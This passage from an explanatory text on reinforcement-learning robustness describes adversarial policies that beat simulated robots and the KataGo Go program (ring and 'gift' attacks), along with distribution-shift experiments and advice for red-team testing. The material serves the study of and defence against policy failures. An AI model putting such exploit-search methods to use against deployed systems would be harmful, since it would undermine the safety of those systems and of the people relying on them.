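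The distinction matters for safety because a policy that has lost its ability mostly causes accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm. For example, a delivery robot that can't steer may hit a wall, but one that steers perfectly to an outdated address will leave the parcel at the wrong place.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Random variation seldom produces the exact situation in which a policy fails, but an opponent that trains against the policy can search for it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents in simulated contests between two robots, including sumo wrestling and football penalties. The policies under attack had trained by self-play, competing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and trained an adversary against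 it for 20 million steps, under 3% as long. Unlike the adversaries used in worst-case training, each adversary could act only through its own body, and could not apply outside forces to the other robot or alter its sensor readings.

In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so the runner couldn't see what the blocker was doing.

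| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

The runner did far better when it couldn't see the adversary, so the adversary was winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

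The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of its matches against one policy but 62% and 45% against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

Training the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play ordinary opponents. One trained against both kinds lost less of that ability, but the ordinary blocker beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. They did so by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. The retraining had apparently removed the runner's confusion, so the new adversaries had to obstruct it physically.

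A general lack of skill might explain the weaknesses of these clumsy simulated robots, but it can't explain those of the best Go programs, which are much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a leading open-source program. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to defeat several superhuman programs.

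Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that featured the ring attack.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's practice games in each round were against the adversary.
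- They trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type that KataGo uses.

The table shows how the defended programs did against adversaries trained to beat them. Search is the number of positions a program examines before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

| Defence | Attack | Search per move | Attack's win rate |
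|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
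| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. The other new attacks all use rings, with stones in slightly different arrangements. A person who understands the original attack can defend against all of them with about the same effort. KataGo trained on many rings, but what it learned was specific to their shapes.

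The defences helped. In each round of training, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had just faced in more than 95% of games, and the separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo searched more deeply. Training that separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but this comparison understates the relative difficulty of attacking because KataGo's total includes learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

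The transformer lost too, so KataGo's network type isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises against itself meets only opponents that judge rings as badly as it does, so they don't exploit its mistake. The opponent's blind spot is thus a feature that stays constant during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much more varied set of attacks, or letting the program keep learning while it is in use.

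### One kind of shift at a time

An agent may also handle one kind of change well and another badly with no opponent involved. Wibowo and colleagues tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, in which an agent has to avoid ten obstacles and reach a goal. They compared DQN, PPO and A2C, an algorithm that like PPO learns from fresh experience. After 250 training episodes they changed one thing and let the agents go on learning for another 150 episodes. They repeated this for five different changes:

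- The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- The obstacles began to move one square per step.
- The agent's view of its surroundings shifted by one square in both directions.
- The penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the goal both shrank to a tenth of their size, while each move became more costly.
- The program rounded the numbers from which the agent chooses its action.

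The table shows the average success rate in the 50 episodes before each change and in the 150 after it, over five runs.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| New starting side | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Moving obstacles | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Shifted view | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| New rewards | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Rounded action choice | 87% | 82% | 81% |

All three algorithms had their highest success rate with the rounded action choice. Among the other four changes, DQN did best with moving obstacles and worst with the shifted view, and PPO did the reverse. The three algorithms' success rates averaged 68%, 66% and 66% over all five changes, so a single robustness score would hide differences of more than 30 points.

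PPO's success rate rose after two of the changes because it was still learning when they happened. Its success rate was even higher with no change. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Because the agents kept learning, the experiment measures how well they recover, not how robust a finished policy is.

Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published results for frozen policies that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. Two training methods, PIE-G and SGQN, did about equally well in the clean condition.

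| Success rate | PIE-G | SGQN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (estimated from training curves) | 86% | 89% |
| Very different colours | 60% | 32% |
| Moving background and lights | 56% | 32% |
| Very different camera position | 16% | 51% |

PIE-G would be the wrong choice for a workshop where people often knock the camera, but anyone who tested only changes in colour and background would choose it.

### Whether such tests are fair

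One objection to these results is that some of the tests are unfair. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" describe the rewarded behaviour equally well, so an agent that learns the second has made no mistake. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the goal in their coin and maze games is underspecified, so misgeneralisation is unavoidable unless the algorithm happens to favour the rule the designers had in mind.

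In another maze, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong, because the training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered.

The reply accounts for the original CoinRun result, but not fully for the mazes with scattered cheese. In those mazes, an agent that headed for the corner would sometimes miss the cheese, so training favoured going to the cheese, yet the agents still relied on location.

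It only partly addresses the Atari failures. In Pong, following the opponent's paddle was a good rule during training. Blüml and colleagues' human players adapted after less than half an hour on the original game, but they already knew about balls, cars and roads from everyday life. Their success shows which rule a person would find natural, but it doesn't show that the training made that rule clear to an agent.

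The reply doesn't account for the adversarial failures. The attacks didn't change the aim in Go, which is to win, and the defended versions of KataGo had even practised against rings. The reply doesn't account for the grid experiment either, because those agents kept learning under the new conditions.

Even where the reply is right that the fault lies in the training conditions and not the learning algorithm, the warehouse robot still ends up at the wrong wall.

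### Finding the failures before use

Developers can hold out whole kinds of perturbation as well as stronger versions of familiar ones. If they have five kinds, they can train five policies, each without one kind, and test each policy on the kind left out of its training. The results give a rough estimate of how the final policy, trained on all five, will handle a sixth. This takes about six times as much training compute, and the estimate will be too optimistic if the sixth kind is unlike the others.

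Testers should add a deliberate search for bad cases to their random tests. A policy that passes 300 random tests without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time in such tests, but it can still fail often against an adversary. Gleave and colleagues' runner lost less than 1% of its contests against random opponents and 86% against the trained adversary. Training one of their adversaries took about eight hours on four processor cores, so the search can take little computing power. It has to target the finished policy, because a repair that stops the last attack may not stop the next. Testers should also report how much computing power the search used, because a search that finds nothing shows only that finding an attack takes more than that.

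Simplified tasks can expose a policy that relies on the wrong feature. A tester can remove hazards, stop moving objects or replace one input with a constant value, as Gleave and colleagues did with the opponent's position. The tester can confirm that the new version is easier by having people try it or by training a new policy on it. Maps of which parts of the screen influence a policy can't replace these tests. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible but doesn't reveal that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

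It also helps to move the goal away from its usual place and watch what the agent does, because an agent can score points without pursuing the goal. The agent in the 2023 CoinRun test collected 59% of the coins without looking for them. Some variations should stay secret until the final test, since developers may otherwise tune their agents to pass them. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own suite.
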